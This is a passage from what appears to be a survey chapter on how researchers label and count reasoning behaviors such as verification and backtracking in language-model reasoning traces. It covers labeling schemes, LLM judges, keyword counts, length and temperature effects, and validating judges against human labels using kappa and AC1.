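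*The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025) also derives its categories from traces. According to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, it groups reasoning strategies into clusters and then steers models toward particular ones. This design suits a researcher who wants to know the range of strategies a model uses, and it doesn't require a second model for comparison.

All these methods rely on what a judge can put into words. In *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead study a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They split traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of R1 into steps and record the activations at the end of each one. They then train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each set of activations from only a few components in a dictionary of 2,048. Each component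 is a direction in the space of activations, and the training uses no behavior labels.

The components come without names, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5 label each step as reflection (re-examining earlier steps), backtracking (switching to a new approach) or other, and looked at which components were most active for each label. Components for reflection and backtracking each clustered together. The two clusters were only modestly separated from each other but much more distinct from the rest. This fits the difficulty of separating checking from changing course with human-written definitions, though GPT-5's uncertainty about the two labels could produce the same pattern.

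The researchers then altered the activations while the model was writing. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the number of reflection steps was 90.5 with no alteration, 58.6 when they suppressed the reflection direction most strongly, and 166.9 when they amplified it most strongly. This is better evidence than a cluster on a chart that the direction is related to the behavior.

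Zhang and colleagues looked for a behavior that had no label by searching for components that made the model's next-token predictions more certain. Adding these "confidence" components cut reflection steps from 90.5 to 33.8 and backtracking steps from 35.5 to 5.9, while the model answered one fewer of the 30 questions correctly. Only the dictionary was built without supervision, because people still chose to look for confidence and decided how to measure it. The method suits questions about what happens inside a model when a behavior appears in its text, but it is less practical for comparing many models, because each one would need its own dictionary.

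### Labels for the links between steps

*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turns each trace into a graph, whereas the schemes above produce lists or counts. The judge splits the text into steps, usually a sentence or part of one, and gives each step one of eight labels, such as planning, reasoning or conclusion. It then connects the steps with links of 14 kinds. Every link runs from an earlier step to a later one, and a step can have several links.

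The following invented trace shows what the links add. The task is to find how many pens there are in 3 boxes of 14 and 5 boxes of 12.

| Step | Text | Step label | Links from earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 14 = 42. | Reasoning | Infer, from the question |
| 2 | 5 × 12 = 50. | Reasoning | Infer, from the question |
| 3 | So there are 42 + 50 = 92 pens. | Conclusion | Infer, from 1 and 2 |
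| 4 | Let me double-check the second product. | Planning | Verify, from 2 |
| 5 | 5 × 12 is 60, not 50. | Reasoning | Infer, from the question; execute, from 4; attack, from 2 |
| 6 | So there are 42 + 60 = 102 pens. | Conclusion | Infer, from 1 and 5; attack, from 3 |

An "execute" link joins a plan to the step that carries it out, and an "attack" link joins a statement to a later one that contradicts or corrects it.

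Suppose the model had instead double-checked the first product, confirmed that it was 42 and repeated the answer of 92. The six step labels would be the same, in the same order, and the trace would still contain one check under the four-behavior scheme, even though this check missed the mistake that the original one corrected. In the graph, however, the "verify" link would start from step 1 instead of step 2, and the wrong product would still lead to the final answer.

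A program can also follow the "infer" links back from the final answer to find the steps that the answer depends on. In the trace above, these are steps 1 and 5, so the mistake in step 2 had no effect on the result. Lee and colleagues did this for three reasoning models and found that 79.6% of incorrect steps had no connection to the final answer. Many were in lines of reasoning that the model later abandoned. A count of errors would not distinguish these steps from mistakes that made the answer wrong.

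Researchers can also use links to search for patterns that a single label can't capture. In a proof by contradiction, a model assumes something false on purpose and then refutes it, which might look like a failed attempt followed by backtracking. In the graph, it appears as an assumption with an "attack" link to a later reasoning step. Lee and colleagues found 161 such patterns, along with 2,514 in which a model appeared to work through alternatives by making one assumption after another. They also separated checks of intermediate steps (19.1 per trace) from checks of a final answer (6.1 per trace).

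Some other schemes are too coarse for this. Marjanović and colleagues divide R1's traces into stages: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, reconsidering it (often several times) and settling on an answer. This gives a useful overview, but Lee and colleagues point out that a short check during the first solution does not get its own label. *Thought Anchors* (2025) labels individual sentences but counts everything within a check of the answer as self-checking, including calculations that *ReasoningFlow* would label as reasoning.

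The main drawback of a graph is the work it takes. Lee and colleagues labeled 31 traces by hand and 1,260 automatically, from five models working on mathematics, science and debate topics. The traces of one model, QwQ-32B, averaged about 456 steps on competition mathematics, and a trace of that length has more than 100,000 pairs of steps that could be linked. The judge looks for the links into one step at a time, but it still reproduces the human annotators' links less well than their step labels. The extra work is hard to justify when the goal is only to measure whether checking becomes more common during RL, but easier to justify when the goal is to find out whether the checks fix anything.

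The links describe how a careful reader would connect the text, which may differ from how the model produced it. Lee and colleagues compared the links with a measure of how much the model's predictions for a later step change when an earlier step is hidden. For QwQ-32B on competition mathematics, this measure predicted the links little better than picking the nearest earlier steps.

### How the labels correspond

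The table below matches the schemes' labels to moves in a trace. The matches are approximate and are based on the schemes' written definitions, since no study has applied all five schemes to the same traces. A dagger (†) marks a word that means something different in another scheme. LOT has no column because its features change with each pair of models.

| Move in the trace | Gandhi and colleagues | Li and colleagues | *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* | Lee and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
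|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a result | Verification | Verification | No separate label | "Verify" link† | Reflection† |
| Abandoning an approach for another | Backtracking† | Backtracking† | Self-correction, in part | "Backtrack" link† | Backtracking† |
| Setting an intermediate target | Subgoal setting | Decomposition and integration; goal management | Planning†; goal tracking | Planning†; "decompose" link | Other |
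| Working back from the goal | Backward chaining† | Backward chaining† | No equivalent; "backward"† means something else | "Decompose" link, in part | Other |
| Trying candidates in turn | None (enumeration in Zeng and colleagues' version) | No direct equivalent | Hypothesis testing | Linked assumptions, in part | Other |
| Expressing doubt or a lack of knowledge | None | Self-awareness† | Uncertainty acknowledgment; self-awareness† | Reflection†, with an "uncertain" link | No separate label |

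The definition of "backtracking" varies the most. For Gandhi and colleagues, backtracking follows the detection of an error. Li and colleagues define it as revisiting and correcting earlier reasoning, which could include fixing an arithmetic slip. Zhang and colleagues require only a switch to a new approach, so a model that has found the answer and then tries a second method to confirm it could count as backtracking. *ReasoningFlow* uses a backtracking link to join one plan to an alternative plan, and the guide's examples include moving on to another consideration. This link points from the old plan to the new one, whereas the arrow in Cai and colleagues' notation points back to the state where the reasoning resumes.

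In *ReasoningFlow*, "verify" marks the start of a check, and a separate "support" or "attack" link may record the result. A model that writes "let me double-check" and then does nothing would still get the "verify" link. Lee and colleagues use "reflection" for an opinion about earlier text, such as "This is confusing", while Zhang and colleagues use it for a re-examination of earlier steps. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* uses "planning" for breaking the problem into explicit parts, while *ReasoningFlow* includes any announcement of what comes next, even "Let me calculate the numerator".

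The two uses of "self-awareness" are closer but still distinct. Li and colleagues define it in terms of the reasoner's own knowledge and abilities, so "I don't remember this formula" fits. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* defines it in terms of what the available information can settle, as in "The question doesn't give the height."

"Backward" is the easiest label to misread. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, it means that a trace starts from the answer options and looks for a justification, not that it uses backward chaining. For example, a model could pick option C on a multiple-choice test and argue for it without working out what the solution requires.

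## Running the annotation: units, prompts, judges and counts

An annotation run has five stages. The researcher samples traces from a model at fixed settings, splits them into units, prompts a judge to label the units, extracts the labels from the judge's replies, and combines them into a number such as an average per trace. Choices at every stage can change the result, even when the definitions of the behaviors stay the same.

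### The reference pipeline

Several later studies adapt the pipeline that Gandhi and colleagues built for Countdown. The original pipeline sampled traces at a temperature of 1.0, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per trace. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. At 1.0 the model samples from its own probabilities unchanged, and at 0 it always takes the most probable token. The temperature and token limit match those used for RL, so the labels describe the kind of text the model was producing in training.

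Gandhi and colleagues gave the judge whole traces instead of splitting them first. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model they chose as a compromise between cost and capability. They prompted it four times per trace, once for each behavior, giving examples of the behavior and asking for the number of distinct occurrences. They set the temperature to 0 to make the results reproducible and limited each response to 512 tokens. They then averaged each behavior's counts over all the traces.

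For the invented trace that makes 84 from 3, 4, 7 and 9, a judge whose labels matched those in the table would return counts of 3 for verification, 2 for backtracking, and 1 each for subgoal setting and backward chaining.

Asking four questions means paying for the judge to read every trace four times. This is cheap for 1,024-token traces, but a 30,000-token trace would require 120,000 tokens of input. Unless the judge lists the passages it counted, nobody can check them, see where they fall in the trace, or compare two judges passage by passage. The word "distinct" is also ambiguous, because a model that confirms the same total three times could receive a count of one or three.

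Extracting the count from a judge's reply can introduce bias. A judge that lists every occurrence before giving a total may run out of tokens on the traces with the most occurrences. Recording an unreadable reply as zero would then make the behavior look rarer than it is, so such replies should be treated as missing data.

### Scanning pretraining data

Gandhi and colleagues also applied the method to documents, to estimate how often these behaviors appear in mathematical pretraining data. They randomly sampled 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and FineMath, two datasets built for mathematical reasoning, and asked four questions about each, for a total of 800,000 replies. They switched to Qwen-2.5-32B, an open-weight model they ran themselves, and used examples better suited to mathematical prose. One example of subgoal setting was a plan to isolate x in the first of two equations before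 substituting it into the second.

Backtracking and verification were infrequent, even in text selected for mathematics. Gandhi and colleagues take this as a sign that standard pretraining rarely exposes a model to them. A plausible reason is that people usually publish the finished solution and leave out failed attempts.

A low average per document can still add up to a large total. If one document in a hundred contained backtracking, a collection of five million would hold 50,000 examples, and the scan can't show how many a model needs. The scan also covered only two public datasets, so it can't establish whether Qwen's developers trained on more such text than Llama's did, which could explain why the two base models behave differently.

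For a second task, Gandhi and colleagues needed only a yes or no for each behavior. They sorted documents into a set that showed the behaviors and a set that showed very little of them, and later trained Llama on these sets. Simpler judgments like this make much larger scans practical. In *DESIGNER*, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave each of 6.5 billion web texts a single score on a five-level scale of reasoning. This score is useful for filtering texts, but not for identifying which behaviors they contain.

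### Labels for responses, steps and sentences

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo, 2026) has the judge label individual sentences in solutions to competitive programming problems instead of counting behaviors. It uses the labels to study which behaviors accompany certain patterns in a model's internal activations. The table compares this approach with three others.

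| Study | Judge | Unit | Judge's output | Reported measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Whole trace | A count for each behavior | Average count per trace |
| Zeng and colleagues | GPT-4o | Whole trace | A list of behaviors, each with a quoted example | Share of traces with the behavior |
| Pardinas and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Step | One of eight labels for each step | Share of steps |
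| Gjølbye and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B | Sentence | One of six labels for each sentence | Rate for each problem, after a majority vote |

Zeng and colleagues use a single prompt, so the judge reads each trace only once. The quoted examples make the labels easy to audit, because a program can confirm that the quotation appears in the trace and a person can decide whether it fits the label. The main drawback is that presence labels don't record how often each behavior occurs. Zeng and colleagues also tell the judge to "actively identify and emphasize" beneficial behaviors and invite it to name others beyond the four, such as creative analogies, which may encourage generous labeling. The researcher then has to discard the extra labels or sort them into categories.

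Pardinas and colleagues get much more detail by having GPT-5.4 process each trace twice. In the first pass, it cuts the trace into steps that together must match the original character for character, so a program can test whether the judge dropped or altered anything. In the second pass, it labels each step. The labels cover the four behaviors, plus setting up the problem, ordinary forward reasoning, stating the final answer, and text that adds nothing new. Researchers can therefore see how much of a trace is checking and what the rest consists of.

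This takes many output tokens, because the judge has to reproduce the whole trace before it labels anything. On problems from the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the model that Pardinas and colleagues started from wrote an average of 16,600 tokens. The judge also sets the length of each step. If it splits one model's text into shorter steps than another's, the two sets of steps are no longer comparable.

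Another weakness of shares of steps is that they depend on everything else in the trace. Suppose a trace has 100 steps, of which 5 are checks and 20 are repetition. If training removes 10 of the repetitive steps, the share of checks rises from 5% to 5.6%, even though the model checks no more than before. Pardinas and colleagues report the average number of steps alongside the shares, which lets readers rule this out.

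With a fixed splitting rule, the judge doesn't have to copy the trace. Gjølbye and colleagues split the text into sentences beforehand, and Zhang and colleagues cut it at a delimiter symbol. Such rules take little compute and are repeatable, so every judge sees the same units. But they ignore the content. For example, "Let me verify this. 9 ÷ 3 = 3. 3 × 4 = 12. 12 × 7 = 84. That works." is one check in five sentences, and a judge could label all five as verification. Merging neighboring sentences with the same label would fix this case, but it would also combine two separate checks in a row into one.

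Gjølbye and colleagues' three judges have only 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Because the models are open-weight, other researchers can repeat the labeling later with the same versions, which may be impossible with a commercial judge. A majority vote removes mistakes that only one judge makes, but keeps any that two or three share. If all three choose different labels, the sentence has no majority. Small judges may also struggle with long traces, and in one of the paper's experiments the reasoning on these programming problems averaged about 40,000 tokens per trace. The published list of six categories has none for ordinary calculation, so it is unclear how a judge should label "3 × 14 = 42".

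The judges in this study did not see the model's name, the problem's difficulty, or whether the answer was correct, because any of these could bias the labels. Other studies could easily take the same precaution.

Researchers also have to decide where a trace ends. For reasoning models, Gjølbye and colleagues use the text that the model marks as thinking. Instruction-tuned models don't mark their thinking, so the trace ends at the first sign of an answer, such as a boxed result. If such a model states its answer and then checks it, the check isn't labeled. Pardinas and colleagues instruct their judge to continue past the first answer, because models often reconsider it. The two rules could produce different verification rates from the same response.

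### Counting keywords

A program can label behaviors by searching for markers such as "wait" or "let me check". This needs no judge, takes almost no time, and gives the same result on every run. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the same token can play different roles in different contexts.

Zeng and colleagues compared keyword search with GPT-4o labeling while they trained DeepSeek-Math-7B with RL. They searched for seven markers: "recheck", "rethink", "try again", "wait", "alternatively", "retry" and "however". The markers stayed rare and their frequency barely changed during training, while the behaviors that GPT-4o identified rose markedly. When they read the labeled passages, they found that many contained none of the markers.

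The comparison shows that a keyword count can miss a change that a judge reports, but it is weaker evidence against keywords in general because it covers only one model and a short keyword list. In one of the published traces, the model introduces its checks with "Let's check", which a slightly longer list would have caught. Zeng and colleagues describe another trace as containing none of the keywords, but it does include "Let's try again". They present a third as implicit verification through recalculation, but the printed text calculates the dot product and the lengths of the two vectors only once each, which looks like ordinary calculation. Some of the gap between the methods may therefore come from the choice of keywords, and some from a judge that labels too freely.

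Keywords seem to work better for models that often repeat the same phrases. Zhang and colleagues print three responses from a distilled version of R1 to a question about polar coordinates: one with the reflection direction amplified, one unaltered and one with it suppressed. They count six, four and two reflection steps, of which four, two and one begin with "Wait". A search for that word would miss a third to a half of the reflection steps but still rank the responses correctly by how much reflection they contain. It would be misleading for comparing this model with one that usually writes "Let's check" instead.

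A keyword count is the better measure when the question is about wording, such as at what point "wait" became common during R1-Zero's training. It also suits work that others must be able to reproduce exactly, and runs with too many traces for a judge. For those runs, a researcher can count keywords in every trace and have a judge label a small sample to check that the words still accompany the behavior. The check is worth repeating during training because RL can change a model's phrasing.

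### How the measure decides the result

Suppose one model writes a 1,000-token trace with three checks, and another writes an 8,000-token trace with eight. Which one checks its work more depends on the measure:

| Measure | 1,000-token trace | 8,000-token trace | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Yes | Yes | Tie |
| Count | 3 | 8 | The longer trace |
| Count per 1,000 tokens | 3 | 1 | The shorter trace |

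All three results are correct, but they measure different things. Presence records whether a model uses the behavior at all, which is useful when the behavior is rare in a base model and the question is whether RL has anything to reinforce. A count measures how much the model checks each attempt, and a rate measures how much of the text consists of checks.

Presence also depends on trace length. If each 1,000-token stretch has an independent 20% chance of containing a check, then 20% of 1,000-token traces will contain at least one, compared with 83% of 8,000-token traces (1 − 0.8⁸). If responses grow from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens during RL, the measured presence of verification will therefore rise sharply even though the model checks no more often per token.

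Results from Pardinas and colleagues show how much the choice of count can matter. After RL, verification rose from 5.3% to 8.1% of their model's steps, an increase of about half. The number of steps per trace was similar, but steps in correct responses were about 35% shorter. If steps in all responses shortened that much, checks per 1,000 tokens more than doubled. The share of traces with at least one check may have barely changed, since most long traces probably contained one already.

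Researchers also have to specify how they average rates across traces. In the two traces above, the mean of the two rates is 2 checks per 1,000 tokens. Dividing the 11 total checks by the 9,000 total tokens gives 1.2, because the long trace has more weight.

Dividing by length is enough only if checks accumulate steadily through a trace. Gjølbye and colleagues correct for length more flexibly by fitting a line that predicts each quantity from the logarithm of the trace's length, then analyzing what the line doesn't explain. Their main analysis concerns how direct a path the model's activations take. In reasoning models, harder programming problems were associated with less direct paths before the correction (a median correlation of −0.73) and more direct paths after it (+0.41). They applied the same correction to the rates of the labeled behaviors. However, when a trace is long because the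 model kept checking, removing the effect of length also removes part of the behavior under study.

### Truncated traces and decoding temperature

Every run limits how much a model can write, and a trace that reaches the limit loses its end. In ten programming traces that Gjølbye and colleagues display, changes of strategy occur throughout, but verification is concentrated toward the end. A low limit would therefore remove more verification than backtracking, and it would affect verbose models more than concise ones.

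Truncated responses can also contain little reasoning. Early in training, a base model may run on into irrelevant text instead of stopping, and a model whose training has collapsed may repeat itself until it reaches the limit. Repeated phrases can inflate the count of a behavior, and irrelevant text lowers its rate. Zeng and colleagues therefore track the share of responses that reach the limit, which they call the clip ratio, and the average length of those that end normally. The clip ratio stayed below 5% for most of their models but was high for Mistral-7B-v0.1, whose responses were incoherent text in a mixture of languages.

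Leaving out truncated traces helps, but it biases the sample toward easier problems, because harder ones tend to produce longer responses. Reporting results with and without them is safer. Gjølbye and colleagues reran their activation analysis without the truncated traces and found the same overall pattern.

The temperature at which a model writes its traces matters most for rare behaviors. Suppose that after a failed attempt, a base model has a 10% chance of choosing a word that begins a new approach and a 90% chance of choosing one that continues the old approach. At temperature 0 it always continues the old approach, so a judge would find no backtracking. At temperature 1.0, a group of 16 samples that all reach this point has an 81% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁶) of including at least one that backtracks. RL could reinforce that backtracking if it leads to the right answer, but labeling only the temperature-0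 traces would miss it.

Low temperatures can also produce repetition. After Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-0.5B at higher temperatures, its output was often repetitive when they used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, at test time. On most benchmarks in their main accuracy comparison, they used greedy decoding for the base models and a temperature of 1.0 for the trained ones. Labels from traces sampled this way would mix the effect of RL with the effect of temperature, so a before-and-after comparison of behaviors needs the same temperature and token limit for both models.

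## Checking the labels against people and other judges

Two sets of traces sampled with the same temperature and token limit are comparable only if the judge makes similar mistakes on both. Suppose a judge mistakes rambling for backtracking. If RL makes a model's text tidier, the judge will report less backtracking even if the model backtracks as often as before. To rule this out, researchers have to compare a sample of the judge's labels with labels they have more reason to trust, usually from people.

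### How a validation works

Validation starts with a sample from each group the study compares, such as a base model and the same model after RL. A simple random sample is inefficient when the behavior is rare. If 3% of a model's sentences contain "wait", a random sample of 60 sentences would include only about two with the word. Researchers therefore often use a stratified sample, which takes a set number of sentences from each category, such as 30 with "wait" and 30 without.

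They then have to weight the results by each category's share of the text. Suppose people find a revision in 20 of the 30 sentences with "wait" and in one of the 30 without it. That is 35% of the sample, but the estimate for all of the model's text is 5.2% (0.03 × 20/30 + 0.97 × 1/30). More than half of this estimate comes from the one revision without "wait". If people had not labeled that sentence a revision, the estimate would be 2.0%.

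People should label the sample without seeing the judge's labels or knowing which model wrote each sentence. Ideally, two people label every item separately before discussing it. How often they agree shows how clear the definition is and limits how closely any judge can match both of them.

Results from Lee and colleagues suggest that agreement depends on whether people see the judge's labels first. When people drew the links between steps from scratch, the judge's links matched theirs with an F1 score of 0.65. (F1 combines the share of the judge's links that people also drew with the share of people's links that the judge found.) When the researchers instead corrected the judge's links on 30 other traces, the F1 score was 0.87. The traces differed, but part of the gap is probably because people accept links they wouldn't have drawn themselves.

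The next step is to calculate agreement for each label separately, since a high average can hide a label with low agreement. Researchers who use the human labels to choose a judge or improve its prompt also need new ones for the final test, because they will tend to pick a judge that happened to do well on the first sample. In *BIASTRACE*, which labels reasoning that leads to socially biased answers, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) used 21 traces to compare judges and prompts, then tested the chosen judge on 86 others. They also dropped two labels on which the judge and the human annotators agreed too little.

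The last step is to check whether the judge's errors differ between the groups, by measuring its sensitivity and specificity in each one. Sensitivity is the share of real instances of the behavior that the judge labels, and specificity is the share of other units that it leaves unlabeled. Estimating both for each group requires far more labels than estimating a single overall figure. For example, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between specificities of 0.95 and 0.80, researchers would need about 75 sentences without the behavior from each group.

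### Kappa, AC1 and rare labels

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of units on which two annotators give the same label. It can be misleading for a rare behavior, because two annotators who hardly ever use a label will agree on most units whether or not they recognize the behavior. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each annotator applied the label at random at their own usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Researchers commonly call values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and values from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, but these cutoffs are only conventions.

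Suppose a judge and a person label 100 sentences as revisions or not:

| | Person: revision | Person: no revision |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: revision | 5 | 5 |
| Judge: no revision | 5 | 85 |

Two raters agree on 90 of 100 sentences, so their observed agreement, p_o, is 0.90. Each labels 10% of the sentences as revisions. By chance, they would both choose "revision" 1% of the time and both choose "no revision" 81% of the time, so their expected agreement, p_e, is 0.82. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

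Gwet's AC1 has the same form but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes-or-no label, p_e is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two annotators' rates. In this example, π is 0.10 and p_e is 0.18, so AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18), or 0.88.

The same table thus produces a mediocre kappa and an excellent AC1. In kappa, a rare label makes chance agreement very high, so each disagreement lowers the score a lot. In AC1, chance agreement is low for a rare label, roughly on the reasoning that annotators guess only when they are unsure, and a lopsided split suggests that they were seldom unsure. The difference disappears when each annotator applies the label to half the sentences. If both annotators had chosen "revision" for 45 sentences, neither had for 45, and each alone had for 5, both measures would be 0.80.

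AC1 has a serious weakness of its own. A judge that never labeled anything a revision would still agree with the person on 90 of the 100 sentences. Its kappa would be 0, but its AC1 would be 0.89, slightly higher than that of the judge that found half of the revisions. Kappa is therefore the safer measure of whether a judge can find rare behaviors. Reporting the counts also helps. For example, the judge that found half of the revisions labeled ten sentences as revisions, and the person agreed on five.

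In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) report kappa and AC1 for two small audits of a judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the first audit, which covered 59 sentences, revisions were rare, and the judge had a kappa of 0.19 and an AC1 of 0.79. In the second, which covered 40 passages, revisions were common, and the judge had a kappa of 0.30 and an AC1 of 0.34. Kou and colleagues conclude that the disagreement in the second audit was real, because AC1 was low too. The high AC1 in the first audit doesn't show that the judge could recognize revisions, since a judge that missed every one could have scored as well. Another judge, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, reached a kappa of 0.63 on the same 59 sentences, so the rarity of revisions doesn't fully explain Qwen's 0.19.

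### Agreement by label and unit

Published agreement figures vary with the label, the unit and who is being compared. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash count the backtracking steps in traces, and two people labeled 60 of the traces for comparison. The table shows their results beside those of four other studies. Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is a chance-corrected measure of agreement with a maximum of 1.

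| Study | Label and unit | Annotators compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* | Uncertainty acknowledgment in a trace | GPT-4o and three other judges | Kappa 0.71 to 0.79 |
| *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* | Confidence calibration in a trace | GPT-4o and three other judges | Kappa 0.56 to 0.81 |
| *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* | Self-correction in a trace | GPT-4o and three other judges | Kappa 0.53 to 0.82 |
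| *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* | Hypothesis testing in a trace | GPT-4o and three other judges | Kappa 0.51 to 0.59 |
| *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* | Six behaviors in a trace | GPT-4o and a manual check | Kappa 0.90 |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Any backtracking in a trace | Gemini 2.5 Flash and people | Kappa 0.71 |
| Roytburg and colleagues | Exact number of backtracking steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash and people | Kappa 0.23 |
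| Gjølbye and colleagues | One of six behaviors for each sentence | Three small judges | Kappa 0.72 |
| Lee and colleagues | Step labels | Pairs of people | Alpha 0.89 |
| Lee and colleagues | Links between steps | Pairs of people | Alpha 0.92 |
| Lee and colleagues | Step labels | A Gemini judge and people | F1 0.87 |
| Lee and colleagues | Links between steps | A Gemini judge and people | F1 0.65 |
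| Ramineni and colleagues | Four behaviors in a trace | DeepSeek-V3.2 and people | Kappa 0.64 to 0.84 |
| Ramineni and colleagues | Two other behaviors in a trace | DeepSeek-V3.2 and people | Kappa 0.30 to 0.46 |

The judge and the people mostly agreed on whether a trace contained backtracking, but they rarely gave the same count. Roytburg and colleagues give the example of a model that suggests four approaches in a row, which could count as four instances of backtracking, one or none. Agreement on exact counts was lowest for law school admission puzzles, at 0.15, and highest for graduate-level science, at 0.55.

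This kappa is a harsh test because it treats counts of 9 and 10 as no closer than counts of 0 and 10. Roytburg and colleagues also compared rankings, and found that the judge and the people ordered the traces by amount of backtracking fairly similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Rankings of whole models agreed more closely. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed only moderately with the consensus of two other Gemini models on whether a trace contained any backtracking (kappa between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the dataset), but its ranking of 12 models by backtracking correlated with theirs at 0.92. Many errors on single traces average out over thousands, so a judge can be accurate enough to show which model backtracks more but not how often either one does.

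Gandhi and colleagues do not appear to have reported any comparison with human labels. They measure the average count per trace, and the judge in Roytburg and colleagues' test did worst on counts. The large differences between models that Gandhi and colleagues report may well hold despite this kind of error, but small differences and exact averages are less trustworthy.

Agreement between judges is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because judges can make the same mistakes. Kou and colleagues call agreement between models "consistency" and agreement with human labels "validity". Gjølbye and colleagues had no human labels, so their kappa of 0.72 measures only consistency. Their three judges disagreed most about whether a sentence was a self-correction or a change of strategy, the same distinction that makes "7 × 8 = 54, no, 56" hard to label.

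*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* reports a manual check of GPT-4o's labels for six behaviors on 120 traces. The researchers agreed with 95.1% of the 720 decisions, with a kappa of 0.90. This seems to show unusually good validity, but the paper doesn't say that the check was blind, and the kappa appears to pool the six behaviors, which can inflate it. GPT-4o also agreed much less with the other judges, with an average kappa of 0.46 to 0.56 across all the behaviors.

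For example, suppose one behavior occurs in 90% of traces and another in 10%, and a judge and a person label both at random, at those rates. They agree on 82% of the traces for each behavior, and each kappa is 0. If a researcher pools the two sets of labels, each annotator has said "present" half the time, so chance agreement drops from 82% to 50% and kappa rises to 0.64. The annotators would get credit just for knowing which behavior is common. The real labels were surely much better than random, but separate figures for the six behaviors would show which ones the judge labels well.

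Some labels produce more disagreement than others. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, judges agreed less about self-awareness and some labels for how a trace organizes its reasoning. Subgoal setting and backward chaining also had lower agreement in the study of "societies of thought". The people who labeled traces for Lee and colleagues agreed closely overall but sometimes differed over whether a sentence was a plan or a piece of reasoning, as when a model says it can use the midpoint formula to find a point. These labels depend more on a line's purpose than on its wording. Judges agreed consistently on uncertainty acknowledgment, which often comes with a phrase such as "I'm not sure".

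Some conclusions hold even when the labels are imperfect. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* tests this for its main measure, Behavioral Lift, which is accuracy when a behavior is present minus accuracy when it is absent. The researchers flipped up to 20% of the labels at random and recalculated the results 1,000 times. For text-only models, the Lift of confidence calibration shrank from 80 to 48 percentage points, but the ranking of the nine behaviors barely changed. Only the Lift of hypothesis testing, which was already close to zero, often changed sign.

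Random errors are less harmful than systematic ones because they weaken a real difference without creating a false one. A judge may make more mistakes on one kind of text than on another, and a judge that sees the correct answers, as GPT-4o did, may be biased by them. Flipping labels at random can't test for either problem.

### An audit that reversed a trend

Kou and colleagues found a case in which a judge's errors did change the conclusion. They mainly studied where models acquire the word "wait", but they also measured how often a model revises its reasoning. They used OLMo-3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, which has published checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from many stages of training, including a zero-RL run. In the labels from their primary judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, revisions fell from 18.0 to 13.8 per 100 sentences during this run.

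To check this, the researchers drew 60 sentences from the base model and the checkpoint at step 1,900. They stratified the sample by whether a sentence contained a marker and whether a simple rule-based detector had flagged it. A panel of ten annotators with PhD-level training then discussed each sentence and agreed on a label. In an earlier version of the audit, an AI agent had drafted labels for the panel to confirm, but this time the panel saw no suggestions. The table compares the weighted results:

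| Source of the labels | Kappa with the experts | Revisions in the base model | Revisions at step 1,900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert consensus | – | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.64 | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.71 | 1.5% | 12.9% |

The experts' labels show revisions becoming much more common, while the Qwen judge's labels on the same sentences show them falling by half. The experts and the Qwen judge gave identical rates for the later checkpoint, so nearly all of the disagreement came from the base model's text, where the Qwen judge labeled 20 times as many revisions as the experts did. Kou and colleagues moved their judge-based findings about revisions out of the paper's main text, following a rule they had set before the audit.

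This problem is not visible in the kappa values. A researcher who saw only 0.64 and 0.71 would probably consider both judges acceptable and the difference between them minor. One likely reason kappa misses the problem is the weighting. If sentences with neither a marker nor a flag made up 90% of the base model's text but only ten of its sampled sentences, each false alarm among those ten would add nine percentage points to the judge's weighted rate. A few such errors would have only a modest effect on a kappa calculated from the whole sample.

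The audit is good evidence that the Qwen judge found far too many revisions in the base model. It is weaker evidence about how much revisions really increased, because the 95% confidence interval for the experts' figure at step 1,900 runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. The panel also produced only one agreed label per sentence, so we can't tell how often the experts would have disagreed working separately.

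A 7-billion-parameter judge may be more prone to this problem than a large commercial model. Gjølbye and colleagues used a judge of that size, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but combined it with two others that could outvote it. Even if a larger judge is more accurate overall, it could still make different mistakes on a base model's text than on a trained model's.

A judge's errors can make a real increase look like a decrease. Suppose that revisions rise from 5% of sentences to 15% during RL, and that the judge finds 90% of them both before and after training. The judge also wrongly labels some other sentences as revisions: 20% of them in the base model's disorderly text, but only 5% in the trained model's clearer text. The measured share of revisions then falls from about 24% to about 18%.

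| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of revisions | 5% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.80 | 0.95 |
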